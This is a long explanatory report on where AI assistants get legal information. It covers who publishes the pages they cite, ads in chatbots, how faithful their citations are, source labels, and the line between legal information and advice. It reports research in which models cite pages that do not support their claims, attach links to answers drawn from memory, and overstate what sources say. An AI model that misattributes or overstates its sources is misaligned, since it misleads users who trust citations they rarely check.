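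In June 2026 Taqtics, a marketing agency for law firms, ran 26 searches for lawyers across eight American metropolitan areas and sorted the AI systems' 236 citations by who owned the page. According to Inter Press Service's *Two Thirds of the Time, an AI Assistant Cites the Party Selling*, 67% went to law firms' sites, about 21% to directories and about 11% to the press.

The sample is small, and the roughly nine citations from each search probably resemble one another. The margin of error on the 67% would be about 6 percentage points if all 236 citations were independent, and about 18 points if the citations within each search were all of one kind. The article also doesn't name the AI systems. The biggest limit is that the searches were for lawyers, not legal rules. Someone who asks which lawyer handles a type of case in Houston can hardly avoid law firms' websites, so the result has little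 bearing on where an assistant finds the deadline for returning a deposit.

The article is itself an interested source. A Taqtics employee wrote it, its first paragraph describes Taqtics' services, and it appeared on a news agency's site through a business newswire. Software that sorted pages by website alone would classify it as news.

Another marketing agency, Firesign, got different results. Its *AI and Law Firm Recommendations* describes thousands of queries asking for the best firms in one small firm's practice areas and reports how often each source appeared in the answers.

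| System | Law firms among the most cited sites | Leading lawyer ranking | Leading news source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 of the top 20 | Chambers, 4.1% of answers | A regional legal trade publication, 6.8% |
| Perplexity | 12 of the top 20 | Super Lawyers, 50.7% | Law360, 1.4% |
| Google AI Overviews | 3 of the top 5 | Chambers, 36.1% | Law360, 22.2% |

ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than any other single source, in 35.6% of its answers, while the other two systems never cited it. Taqtics measured shares of citations and Firesign measured shares of answers, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the three systems differ too much for one pooled figure, like Taqtics' 67%, to describe them all. Firesign adds that ChatGPT has less than a 1% chance of giving the same list of brands twice, so repeating 26 searches a week later might give different results.

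Goodman, writing in the *Law Society Gazette*, cites a larger count by Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams. Muck Rack examined more than a million AI citations and found that over 27% were to journalism, rising to 49% when a question implied that recent information mattered. All three companies sell marketing or publicity services and benefit when law firms worry about whom AI cites.

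For ordinary questions about the law, the closest evidence also comes from marketers. In Digital Nomads HQ's Australian sample, law firms were not the leading sources. In *AI as the New Front Door to Legal Services*, Cook, whose company advises firms on their online visibility, reviewed fifty American law firm websites. Cook picked pages that should answer common questions, such as how to file for divorce in a given state, and checked whether Google's AI Overview cited them. It often cited other sites instead, even when the firm had the right answer in more detail.

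So firms probably get a smaller share of the citations when people ask about legal rules than when they ask for a lawyer, but Cook gives no percentages. A count by someone with nothing to sell, using questions like the one about the deposit, would be more useful than all of these.

### Writing pages for AI to cite

Law firms now design pages for AI systems to quote, as well as to rank high in search results. Marketers call the newer practice generative engine optimisation or answer engine optimisation. In June, Bland (2026), in *ChatGPT ads will not allow law firms for now*, recommended it as firms' best way to get clients from ChatGPT, because OpenAI didn't accept legal advertising at the time.

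In Cook's review, AI Overview more often cited pages that answered the question in the first sentence or two than pages that opened with remarks about stress or the value of hiring a lawyer. The cited pages often had the client's question as a heading, with a short, self-contained answer beneath it. Some firms also add FAQPage markup, code that identifies questions and answers for software. Details of local court procedure helped, while slow pages and pop-ups made it harder for software to find the main text.

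Cook also recommends naming the lawyer who wrote or reviewed a page and citing the statute. Google's guidelines put legal information in the "Your Money or Your Life" category, where mistakes can seriously harm people, and place more emphasis there on expertise and clear authorship.

Law firms also influence what other websites say about them. The marketers Goodman interviewed recommend using the same message on the firm's site, in directories, on social media and in the press. Firesign found that AI Overviews treat press releases on paid newswires as news, and it suggests that firms announce rankings in such releases. An assistant may then find a directory entry, a news item and a firm's website that all praise the same lawyer in words the firm supplied. It should not count them as independent confirmation.

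Much of this advice is good for the public, because a page that gives the rule first, names its author and links to the statute is easy to read and check. But the advice gives firms no reason to mention a free alternative. If the injury firm followed all of it, "You usually have three years to claim" would move to the top of the page and AI systems would cite the page more often, but it still wouldn't mention the free claims service.

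Cook warns that AI summaries may also omit exceptions and jurisdictional limits while sounding authoritative. One marketing director told Goodman that a firm may spend a long time on an article and then lose control over how a model extracts and reshapes it.

### What the advertising rules require of lawyers

Cook explains that American rules on lawyer advertising generally forbid false or misleading statements and claims that create unjustified expectations. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.1, which most states have adopted in some form, a statement is also misleading if it omits a fact needed to keep the statement as a whole from being materially misleading.

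The rule covers what lawyers communicate about themselves and their services, so it probably doesn't require the injury firm to mention free routes. An American firm that gives the correct filing deadline but never mentions small claims court would probably comply. It would violate the rule if it claimed that nobody can sue without a lawyer.

Some rules require firms to label their advertisements. Webris' *ChatGPT ads open to law firms* (2026), a guide from another marketing agency, mentions disclaimers, "attorney advertising" labels and limits on testimonials. Disclaimers and labels warn people who read the firm's page, but an assistant that retrieves one passage from the middle may never receive the label at the bottom. The user then gets the firm's words without the warning.

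Cook thinks regulators are unlikely to hold a firm responsible for every way a search engine paraphrases its public pages, because the rules assume that lawyers address the public directly. So in practice, the assistant's developer has to make sure users still learn who wrote the text.

### When the assistant's operator gains too

The company that operates an assistant may earn money from what people do after they read an answer, perhaps through advertising or through fees that a lawyer or matching service pays for each client referred. The assistant could therefore steer people even if it used only disinterested pages. Unlike a publisher's interest, which affects what a page contains, the operator's interest can affect which pages the assistant selects, which next step it suggests, and what appears beside the answer.

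In January 2026, OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026), the ads were for logged-in American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. Webris describes them as "Sponsored" cards below the answer.

In April, OpenAI stopped automatically excluding ads from conversations about legal advice. According to Webris, it banned ads for legal services on 4 June and reversed the ban on 31 August. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, allow ads from licensed professionals in the US for services such as immigration, personal injury and document preparation, but still prohibit ads for legal services everywhere else.

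The August wording, as Webris quotes it, required a licence in the jurisdiction where the ad appears. The November wording refers only to "licensed professionals in the US", and under it, advertisers may have to prove they hold a licence. Advertisers must still follow the law of the places they target, but a tenant in Buffalo shouldn't take a sponsored card as proof that the lawyer can practise in New York.

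OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations that involve "urgent legal jeopardy", housing instability or serious financial hardship. If its systems detect the situation, the Houston tenant who asks about appealing an eviction should see no ads. A tenant who asks about a deposit might still see them. The policy also bans ads for debt settlement and credit repair, which gives debtors some further protection.

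But the policy also bans ads from government bodies, including information about government services. A public body that offers a free claims service therefore can't advertise below an answer about filing deadlines, though an injury firm can. Webris, in a guide published before its own ads had run, suggests that injury firms target the conversation "How long do I have to file a claim in Florida". The user will see the free service only if the assistant includes it in the answer.

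Webris quotes OpenAI's assurance that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true, OpenAI can earn more from conversations that leave people wanting a lawyer than from ones that end with a free form. That incentive is a reason for outsiders to test whether the answers have changed, though it doesn't prove that any have.

Other companies have made different choices:

- Google shows ads in AI Overviews. Early in 2026, Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* excluded "sensitive" subjects such as finance, healthcare and politics. The list ended with "and more" and didn't mention law, so it leaves the position of legal services unclear.
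- Google is also expanding ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported in October that they were coming to ten more countries, with clear labels, and that Americans would start to see them after follow-up questions. The UK was due to get them by the end of the year, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*.
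- Microsoft had ads in Copilot before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out.
- Anthropic has ruled out ads and sponsored links beside conversations, in Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*.

Keeping ads out of an assistant removes one of the operator's interests but doesn't change the publishers' interests. Claude had no ads and still recommended the closed firm in Maidenhead.

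### Whether interested sources deserve less weight

The argument for discounting interested sources goes like this:

1. The publisher gains if the reader takes a particular step.
2. A publisher in that position shapes the page to make that step more likely.
3. The shaping carries over into the assistant's answer.
4. The user can't see it, and so can't allow for it.
5. The assistant should therefore give the page less weight.

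How a publisher gains from the answer is usually easy to see. A phone number, an offer of a free consultation and a list of services are all strong clues. The interest behind a directory or a press release is harder to identify, but a developer can often work it out from the website's terms or the author's employer.

A publisher's commercial interest is much more likely to affect which topics a page covers and what next step it suggests than how it states the rule. An injury firm, for example, gains nothing by giving the wrong deadline, since a client who arrives too late is worth nothing to it, and the mistake could lead to professional discipline and damage its reputation. But the firm has good reason to emphasise how complicated a claim is and no commercial reason to mention the free service.

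The slant carries over only in part. Cook found that AI Overview favours direct answers over marketing language, so an assistant may well drop the firm's sales talk. Omissions are harder to remove, because an assistant that reads only pages that leave out the free service will leave it out too, unless the model learned about it in training. Links to paid services can also carry over, as they did in the refund answers.

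Users are badly placed to notice when a source's publisher gains from the answer. In a survey of 4,189 UK adults for Which?, 34% believed that AI tools draw on authoritative sources, and 47% of those who search with AI trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent. Cook adds that a summary appears under Google's name, with little to show whose page it came from.

The premises are thus mostly sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Giving a source less weight helps when the assistant doubts that a statement is true. It does nothing about a fact that the source leaves out. If an assistant gives the injury firm's page half its usual weight, the answer will still be three years, and it will still lack the free service. A better conclusion is that the assistant may use an interested page for the rule, after checking it, but should look elsewhere for the user's options. (Whether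 models already treat the same text differently depending on its publisher is something that tests can measure.)

Law firms' pages are often the clearest and most local ones that a search returns, like Lone Star Land Law's article on Texas deposits. An assistant that ignored them would probably give vaguer answers.

The reply is true only of the better pages. Many of the sites Cook reviewed put the answer after long introductions, and many of their local pages had little more than a city's name and an invitation to call. A substantial share of the articles named no lawyer and cited no statute. Even an excellent page on local law is a poor guide to whether the reader needs to hire the lawyer who wrote it.

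### Excluding, confirming, labelling and supplying

An assistant can handle an interested page in four ways. The table applies each one to the passenger in Leeds.

| Approach | What the passenger gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the page | A deadline from an official or charity page, if the search finds one | Loses clear local explanations |
| Confirm it against a primary source | Three years, checked against the Limitation Act 1980 | The free service is still missing |
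| Label it | Three years, with a note that an injury firm published the page | The passenger doesn't know what the firm left out |
| Supply what it omits | Three years, plus the free service | Takes another search, and the service may not cover this accident |

Excluding interested sources is hard to do consistently. A rule against publishers that gain from what the reader does next would remove the landlords' association and most commercial legal websites, but also HMRC. Exclusion makes sense for a narrower group, such as refund companies with a record of fraudulent claims, where sending anyone to the page is itself harmful.

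Every deadline is worth checking against the statute, whoever published it. The check catches honest mistakes as well as slanted statements, and it is quick when the page cites the statute. But it can't reveal an alternative that neither the page nor the statute mentions. The Limitation Act, for example, sets the time limit for a claim but doesn't cover where to make one cheaply.

Labelling a source is a way to warn the user to be careful. This works well for the landlords' guide, because a tenant who knows who wrote it can treat its view of wear and tear with some scepticism. It helps less with the injury firm's page, because few passengers would guess from the word "solicitors" that a free claims service exists.

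To find what a page omits, the assistant needs to search independently of that page. Once it knows the type of problem and the place, it can look for a free official service, a complaints scheme or compulsory first step, and a charity that gives free help. A developer could list these in advance for common problems such as deposits, dismissals, debts and minor injuries, and review the list when the law changes. The assistant must still check that each result applies to the user's place and date, as it would with any other source. Official Injury Claim, for example, covers accidents in England and Wales since 31 May 2021 and excludes injured pedestrians and cyclists, so the assistant should also find out how the user was hurt before recommending it.

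An assistant should put the free service first and say that it is free. If it also mentions a paid one, it should give the fee and explain what the user would get for it. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the government's free refund service beside paid companies, and a taxpayer looking at the links might have thought they all did the same job at the same price.

These approaches work well together. For the passenger, the assistant could take the explanation from the firm's page, check the three years against the Act, name the firm as the source, and mention the free service and its limits. This would take two more lookups and perhaps three more sentences. A quick question about what "whiplash" means in law would need none of this, because the answer wouldn't encourage the reader to buy anything.

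When a user asks for a lawyer, the source may leave out that a firm has been fined or closed. The assistant should check the regulator's register before it names a firm, and tell the user if it couldn't. In England, this check would have shown that the firm in Maidenhead had closed, but it could still miss a fine if the SRA had taken the record offline after three years.

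## Showing readers where a legal answer comes from

After checking the place, the date, the authority and the publisher's interest, an assistant still has to show the tenant what it found. Most assistants put a link after a sentence or list a few sites under the answer. A link is a small part of the answer's provenance, the record of each statement's source and of who published that source and when.

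### Three properties of a citation

Suppose an assistant writes that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, and links to the California Courts' guide. A reader will probably assume that the page exists, that it supports the sentence, and that the assistant got the figure from it. Any of these can be false. The assistant may have invented the address, or linked to a real guide about evictions that never mentions deposits. Or it may have produced the figure from its training and attached a supporting page afterward. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) calls this last kind of citation correct but unfaithful.

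An unfaithful citation does no harm while the model's memory matches the cited page. But if California shortened the deadline to 14 days and the courts updated their guide, the model might still write 21 days and link to a page that gives 14.

### How often the cited page supports the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with cited reports. Their software fetched every cited page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table gives the percentage of citations that passed for four of the models.

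| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A tenant who clicks a link and finds a real page about deposits has learned little about whether the page gives the same deadline as the answer.

The marking was strict. A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and a citation failed if the judge was unsure. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for supported facts fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. A question about a deposit deadline needs only a few searches, so the figures near 80% are probably the better guide.

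Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. Google's AI Overviews did much worse on health questions. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of these questions to Google in September and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

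The AI company Oumi found that as AI Overviews became more accurate, the pages they linked to supported them less well. According to The Decoder, the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of the correct AI Overviews written by Gemini 2 and 56% of those written by Gemini 3. Oumi also makes the classifier that Agnoli and colleagues used. When that classifier disagreed with human coders, it usually marked a supported statement as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this, but Oumi's own figures may be somewhat too high.

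Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. A page that is itself wrong can support a false statement, as Get Deposit Back's page on New York would.

A correct legal answer can cite the wrong provision. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) examined 371 answers from Google's Gemma model that reached the right result on civil-law questions without citing the right article. Of these, 241 cited other articles and 130 cited none. Many of the wrong articles were near the right one in the code, so a layperson would have little chance of noticing the error.

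A claim can also go further than the page cited for it. An assistant might cite section 7-108 for "New York landlords must return deposits within 14 days" without mentioning that some dwellings are exempt. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured this kind of overstatement in research reports by newer models. On the paper's largest set of questions, an LLM judge found that 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited pages justified, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Those reports had to weigh conflicting studies, which is harder than restating a deadline. But GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and a model that hasn't opened a statute can easily miss its exceptions.

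### Answers from memory with a link attached

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model used the page it cites. They took a fact that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false version, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

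Six small open models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. The four larger ones still included a citation in 89% to 100% of those answers.

For a legal assistant, this also tests what happens after an amendment, when every retrieved page gives a new figure but the model learned the old one in training. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. A change from 30 days to 14 is probably closer to the small shift. But the questions were general knowledge, and nobody seems to have run this test on statutes or on the strongest current models.

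Developers often use a second model to check whether a passage supports a sentence. In this experiment, such a checker did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rated the answers from memory as better supported, even though none of the 35 cited passages contained the date in the answer.

A simple text search would have worked better. The date was missing from all 35 of those passages, but present in 96.5% of the passages cited for the other answers. A search that flagged every missing date would have caught all 35 and wrongly flagged about 13 others. Software could just as easily search a cited statute for "21".

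### Pages read but not cited

Assistants also read pages that they don't cite. Researchers audited 13,929 answers from 11 search-using models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers date from March and April 2025 and came from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same question. For each answer, the researchers calculated what they called the attribution gap, which is the number of relevant pages in the model's search log minus the number of pages it cited.

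About 30% of the answers cited nothing, and in 15.6% the log showed no search at all, although every model was in search mode. The rest of the results depended heavily on the company:

| Models | Answers with no citation | Expected gap for a typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 92% | 3.04 pages |
| Perplexity Sonar | not given separately | 3.12 pages |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 25% | 0.18 pages |

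OpenAI's low figure probably doesn't mean that its models credited nearly everything they read. The researchers suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from the logs it disclosed, and 7% of the GPT-4o citations were also missing from those logs. Outsiders can't measure the gap between what a model reads and what it cites if the company decides which pages the log contains.

The models are old, and the answers came through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may have shown more links. The researchers were mainly concerned with publishers' lost income, and one of them founded a publishing company. They didn't test whether the citations were accurate.

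An uncited page can still shape the answer and mislead a layperson. If an assistant takes its advice on hiring a lawyer from a personal injury firm's article but cites only the statute, the answer looks impartial. The provenance record should therefore include every page the model received, even if the reader sees only a few of them.

### What a source label should contain

A legal source label should give the reader the information a lawyer would want before relying on a page, and software can fill in most of it.

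| Field | Where the system can get it | What to show if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Place covered | The jurisdiction label in the index, or the text itself | "State not identified" |
| Publisher and type of text | A maintained list of known sites, or the site's "about" page | "Publisher not identified" |
| Publisher's stake | The type of publisher, the services it sells and the site's terms | "Not checked" (never "none") |
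| Version date | The official record of when the wording took effect, or a web page's revision date | "Undated" |
| Date last checked | The system's own log | "Not checked against current law" |
| Supporting passage | A copy of the exact words in the stored page | Leave out the claim, or tell the reader that no source was found |

The place covered describes the source, while a scope statement describes the whole answer, and software can compare the two before the reader sees either. The label needs both dates because official records of amendments can lag behind the law. "Date last checked" should mean the day the system compared the passage with the official text, because a law firm's article downloaded today may already be out of date.

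Software should copy the passage from the stored page, because a model may change a word when retyping it. Some tools make this fairly easy. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's Citations API, which points to the exact characters in a document that a citation refers to.

Here are two labels for the California deadline. The law firm's article is invented, but it gives the correct deadline of 21 days, as Castelblanco's page does. The dates are illustrative.

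| Field | Official code | Law firm's article |
|---|---|---|
| Place covered | Homes in California | Homes in California |
| Publisher and type of text | California Legislature; statute | A California law firm; article explaining the law |
| Publisher's stake | None in a deposit dispute | Earns fees if a tenant hires the firm |
| Version date | In force since 1 January 2026 | Undated |
| Date last checked | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026; deadline matches the code |
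| Supporting passage | Section 1950.5(h): "No later than 21 calendar days after the tenant has vacated the premises" | "Your landlord has 21 days to return your deposit." |

Both labels support the same answer, but the second gives the tenant reason to be careful with the firm's advice about what to do next. If the text came from the Santa Clara County court's website, the first label should name the court as host and the Legislature as author.

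Showing six fields after every sentence would make the answer hard to read. An assistant could show one line, such as "California Civil Code, section 1950.5(h). Applies if the home is in California. Checked 5 December 2026", and open the rest when the reader taps it. The assistant should note a missing date or a commercial stake in the recommended next step in the visible line, because either could change what the reader does.

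This arrangement also fits what users ask for. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight AI users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). The users wanted sources tied to specific claims and tended to prefer panels that open within the answer over pop-ups. They also liked excerpts, which saved them from searching a page. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a display that reveals the supporting passages step by step, and participants opened the source papers more often with it than with an ordinary chatbot for documents.

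### What readers do with sources

Only about 1% of visits to a Google results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The researchers could match only the first three sources. The searches also covered every subject, and someone facing eviction has more reason to click than someone looking up a film.

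People often don't check an AI system's references, even when they have a reason to. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

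People say they are more careful than this. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, and only 39 people said they never did.

Citations affect trust even when nobody opens them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links made a representative sample of 4,927 Americans trust AI search answers more, and that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations increased trust, while people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

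Telling people that an AI wrote a piece of legal advice doesn't seem to make them more careful with it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. In the first, 100 people read 18 pieces of advice on traffic, planning and property law, half by ChatGPT and half by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. Those who didn't know who had written the advice gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. Those who did know gave ChatGPT 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

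The second experiment repeated the test with 78 people who didn't know the source, and ChatGPT again scored higher, at 7.08 against 6.82. In the third, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart. In a summary published by the news site Stuff, the researchers put the participants' average score at 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The ratings were of invented or borrowed problems, so they don't show what people would do about their own homes. The lawyers also worked unpaid and had to be brief. But the result suggests that a notice such as "written by AI" won't make up for a weak source.

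Stanford Law School students interviewed 43 American adults, about half of them in a California courthouse (Stanford Law School, 2024). Each person imagined finding an eviction notice at home and asked ChatGPT, Bard or Bing Chat about it. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after they used it. Some who said they distrusted it still took details for granted, such as the number of days an ordinance required.

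The participants also rated possible features for usefulness, again out of 6:

| Feature | Rating |
|---|---|
| List of websites with more information | 5.3 |
| Location picker | 4.8 |
| Checkmark for information approved by experts | 4.3 |
| Warning labels | 3.9 |
| Government logo beside official information | 3.4 |

Bard already had a button that ran a web search to check its answer, but nobody in the interviews used it. A high rating for a list of websites is therefore weak evidence that people would visit them.

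### Labels compared with checks by the system

Links to sources help readers catch an assistant's mistakes only if they open them. If 1,000 tenants receive the wrong deadline with a link and click as rarely as the people in the Google data, about 10 will open it. Many of the others will trust the answer more because of the link. This added trust is greatest among less educated people, so a developer who relies on links leaves the checking to those who are probably least able to do it.

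This is a strong argument against bare links and badges. In the Blind Justice UK tests, the "SRA-regulated" badge made firms look sound without disclosing their fines, and a green tick beside a legal answer could mislead in the same way. The argument is weaker against a label that displays specific facts. A tenant in Houston who reads "Applies if the home is in California" can see that the answer doesn't apply to her without clicking anything or knowing any law.

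There is little direct evidence that such labels work. Warren and colleagues tested source icons and statements of confidence on 5,151 people. The effects on how people judged the chatbot were small and disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was correct. The study didn't include quoted passages or legal questions.

Alternatively, the assistant can check each claim before it answers, which protects every reader, including those who never look at a source. The assistant then also has to find the law it is talking about. In one of Schneiders and colleagues' cases, the question referred to the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT explained the offence under that name, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. An assistant that had to fetch the text first would have found no law with the name in the question.

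Automatic checks also miss problems. *GANDR* (2026) describes a legal assistant that checks every claim against its cited source. Two people with legal training labelled 148 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts, and agreed on 131. Among those 131, the tool caught 87.5% of the claims they thought needed attention, and 80% of its warnings were justified. These figures imply that it flagged 96 claims and passed 35, of which 11 needed attention. The sample is small, but a reader shown a tick beside each of the 35 would have been misled about nearly a third of them. The tool would probably catch a smaller share of problems in real use, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many claims it had flagged.

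The system should do the checks that need documents or legal knowledge, such as whether the cited section contains "21 calendar days" and whether that wording is still in force. The label should show the facts that a reader can compare with her own situation, such as where the home is, when she moved out and who profits if she calls a firm.

When a check fails, the assistant should search again, or remove the deadline and tell the tenant that it couldn't confirm one. Leaving the deadline in with a warning is riskier, because the people in Stanford's interviews tended to accept the number of days even when they said they didn't trust the tool.

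## When legal information becomes unauthorized legal advice

An assistant that makes all these checks ends up telling a particular tenant what her landlord owes her, which may be illegal without a licence in much of the United States.

Unauthorized practice of law means doing, without a licence, work that the law reserves for lawyers. Courts usually separate legal information, which states the law, from legal advice, which applies it to someone's facts. For example, "A New York landlord has 14 days to return a deposit" is information, while "Your landlord missed the deadline, so sue for the full amount" is advice.

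Lawyers have never agreed on where legal information becomes legal advice. In 2002 an American Bar Association task force drafted a model definition of the practice of law, based on applying legal principles and judgment to a person's circumstances. Federal antitrust agencies objected that the definition would stop laypeople from offering useful services, and the association left each state to write its own.

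### What different places reserve to lawyers

One of two Illinois statutes on the subject, the Illinois General Assembly's *Attorney Act*, bars any "person" from practising as an attorney without a licence. Courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 and award actual damages. The Act doesn't define legal practice, so the courts have defined it. In its complaint against OpenAI, the American insurer Nippon Life (2026) relies on a 1933 Illinois Supreme Court decision that counted "all advice to clients" on legal matters as legal practice.

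The other statute, from 1917, covers companies. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly publishes, a corporation may not "render or furnish legal services or advice". A later section exempts non-profit corporations and associations that help people without means to bring or defend civil cases. But the same section forbids any corporation to provide services that an unlicensed person couldn't lawfully provide, so the exemption may be narrower than it looks.

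Bar associations have read these laws strictly. In one *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*, an Illinois State Bar Association committee recalled its earlier view that a layperson may complete and file official company forms, but that anyone who advises on completing them assists in unauthorized practice. Another of the association's opinions describes a trend towards letting laypeople complete printed forms as long as nobody gives legal advice. These opinions don't bind a court.

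Texas started with a similarly broad definition. Section 81.101 of its Government Code covers advice and any other service that requires legal skill or knowledge. In January 1999 a federal judge applied it to ban the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in wills and leases. The legislature amended the section within months. It now excludes books, forms, computer software and similar products, including those on websites, if they "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

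England and Wales reserve much less legal work. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, such as appearing in court, conducting litigation and preparing certain property and probate documents. General legal advice isn't one of them, so an unqualified person can charge for it as long as they don't pose as a solicitor. Other statutes restrict a few kinds of advice, including immigration advice.

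| Law | What it reserves | A company whose chatbot advises a tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Attorney Act | Practising as an attorney, which includes advice to clients | Unclear, since the tenant may not be a "client" |
| Illinois corporation statute | Legal advice and services from most for-profit companies | Probably in breach, if the answer counts as advice |
| Texas Government Code | Advice and services that need legal skill, but not software with a prominent notice | Probably lawful with the notice, if a chatbot counts as software |
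| Legal Services Act, England and Wales | Six activities, not including general advice | Lawful |

The Texas legislature was thinking of boxed software that filled in fixed forms. A chatbot is also software on a website, but it writes a new answer for each person, and a court could treat that as a service rather than a product.

### Whether accuracy makes an assistant's answer legal advice

Where the law reserves advice to lawyers, the checks on place and date seem to create a problem:

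1. Applying the law to a person's facts is the practice of law.
2. An assistant that asks a user for the place and date, and answers accordingly, applies the law to that person's facts.
3. An assistant that asks for neither only describes the law in general.
4. The more accurate assistant is therefore closer to breaking the rule.

The first premise is false in England and probably doesn't apply to software in Texas. Even under broader definitions, courts have often looked for more, such as a personal relationship. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions by a non-lawyer. It adopted the opinion of a dissenting judge in the court below, who had reasoned that a book offers general advice to the public and involves no relationship of trust with any particular reader. A chatbot's developer could make the same argument, but less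 convincingly, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can ask the user what happened.

An assistant can use a fact about a user to select a legal rule or to apply one. When a tenant says that she lives in Buffalo, the assistant uses the city to select a rule, and every other tenant in New York whose home isn't exempt gets the same 14-day period. A publisher could print the answers in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each type of period. The assistant asks where she lives only to find the right cell. It would be applying the rule if it decided what the rule implies for her dispute.

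Suppose she moved out on 1 November and hasn't heard from the landlord. The answers below go progressively further.

| Answer | What the assistant does | Likely treatment where advice is reserved |
|---|---|---|
| "A New York landlord has 14 days." | Selects a rule | Information |
| "Fourteen days from 1 November is 15 November." | Does arithmetic | Usually information |
| "Your landlord has lost the right to keep any of the deposit." | Applies the rule to her dispute | Often advice |
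| "You should sue for the full amount." | Recommends a step | Advice |
| "Here is your claim, ready to file." | Drafts a court document | Legal practice under the Illinois definition |

Asking for place and date is necessary for all five answers, but the questions alone don't turn the first into advice.

Court clerks and law librarians already give the public legal information without giving legal advice. The Judicial Council of California's guide for court clerks, *May I Help You?*, lets clerks explain procedures, define terms and identify forms, but not recommend a course of action or predict a result. Many American courts train staff to answer "How do I?" but not "Should I?", though they differ on whether a clerk may calculate a deadline. Law librarians routinely ask which state a problem arose in and when, so they can find the right code for the right year, but they don't tell the reader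 what a section means for her case.

Court clerks also have to avoid helping one side against the other, so some of the limits on them protect the court's neutrality. Because a chatbot's developer doesn't have that duty, a private assistant could reasonably go further than a clerk.

The distinction between selecting and applying a rule is not always reliable. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that a provider of bankruptcy software had practised law in California without a licence. The software used a debtor's answers to choose which property to list as exempt from creditors, and it supplied the legal citations. Choosing an exemption is a kind of rule selection, but unlike reading "Buffalo" as New York, it required legal judgment about the debtor's property.

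Deciding which place's law applies, and as of what date, can require such judgment too, as with the Houston programmer's contract or a dispute that involves several events. An assistant can lower the risk by naming the laws that might apply and explaining what the choice depends on.

The third premise fails because an assistant that doesn't ask may still give specific advice. If it tells the Buffalo tenant, "Your landlord has 30 days, so wait", it has still given her advice, but the advice is wrong because it applies Texas law to her dispute. Under these rules the safest answer is "Deadlines vary, so consult a lawyer", which is accurate but nearly useless to someone who can't afford one.

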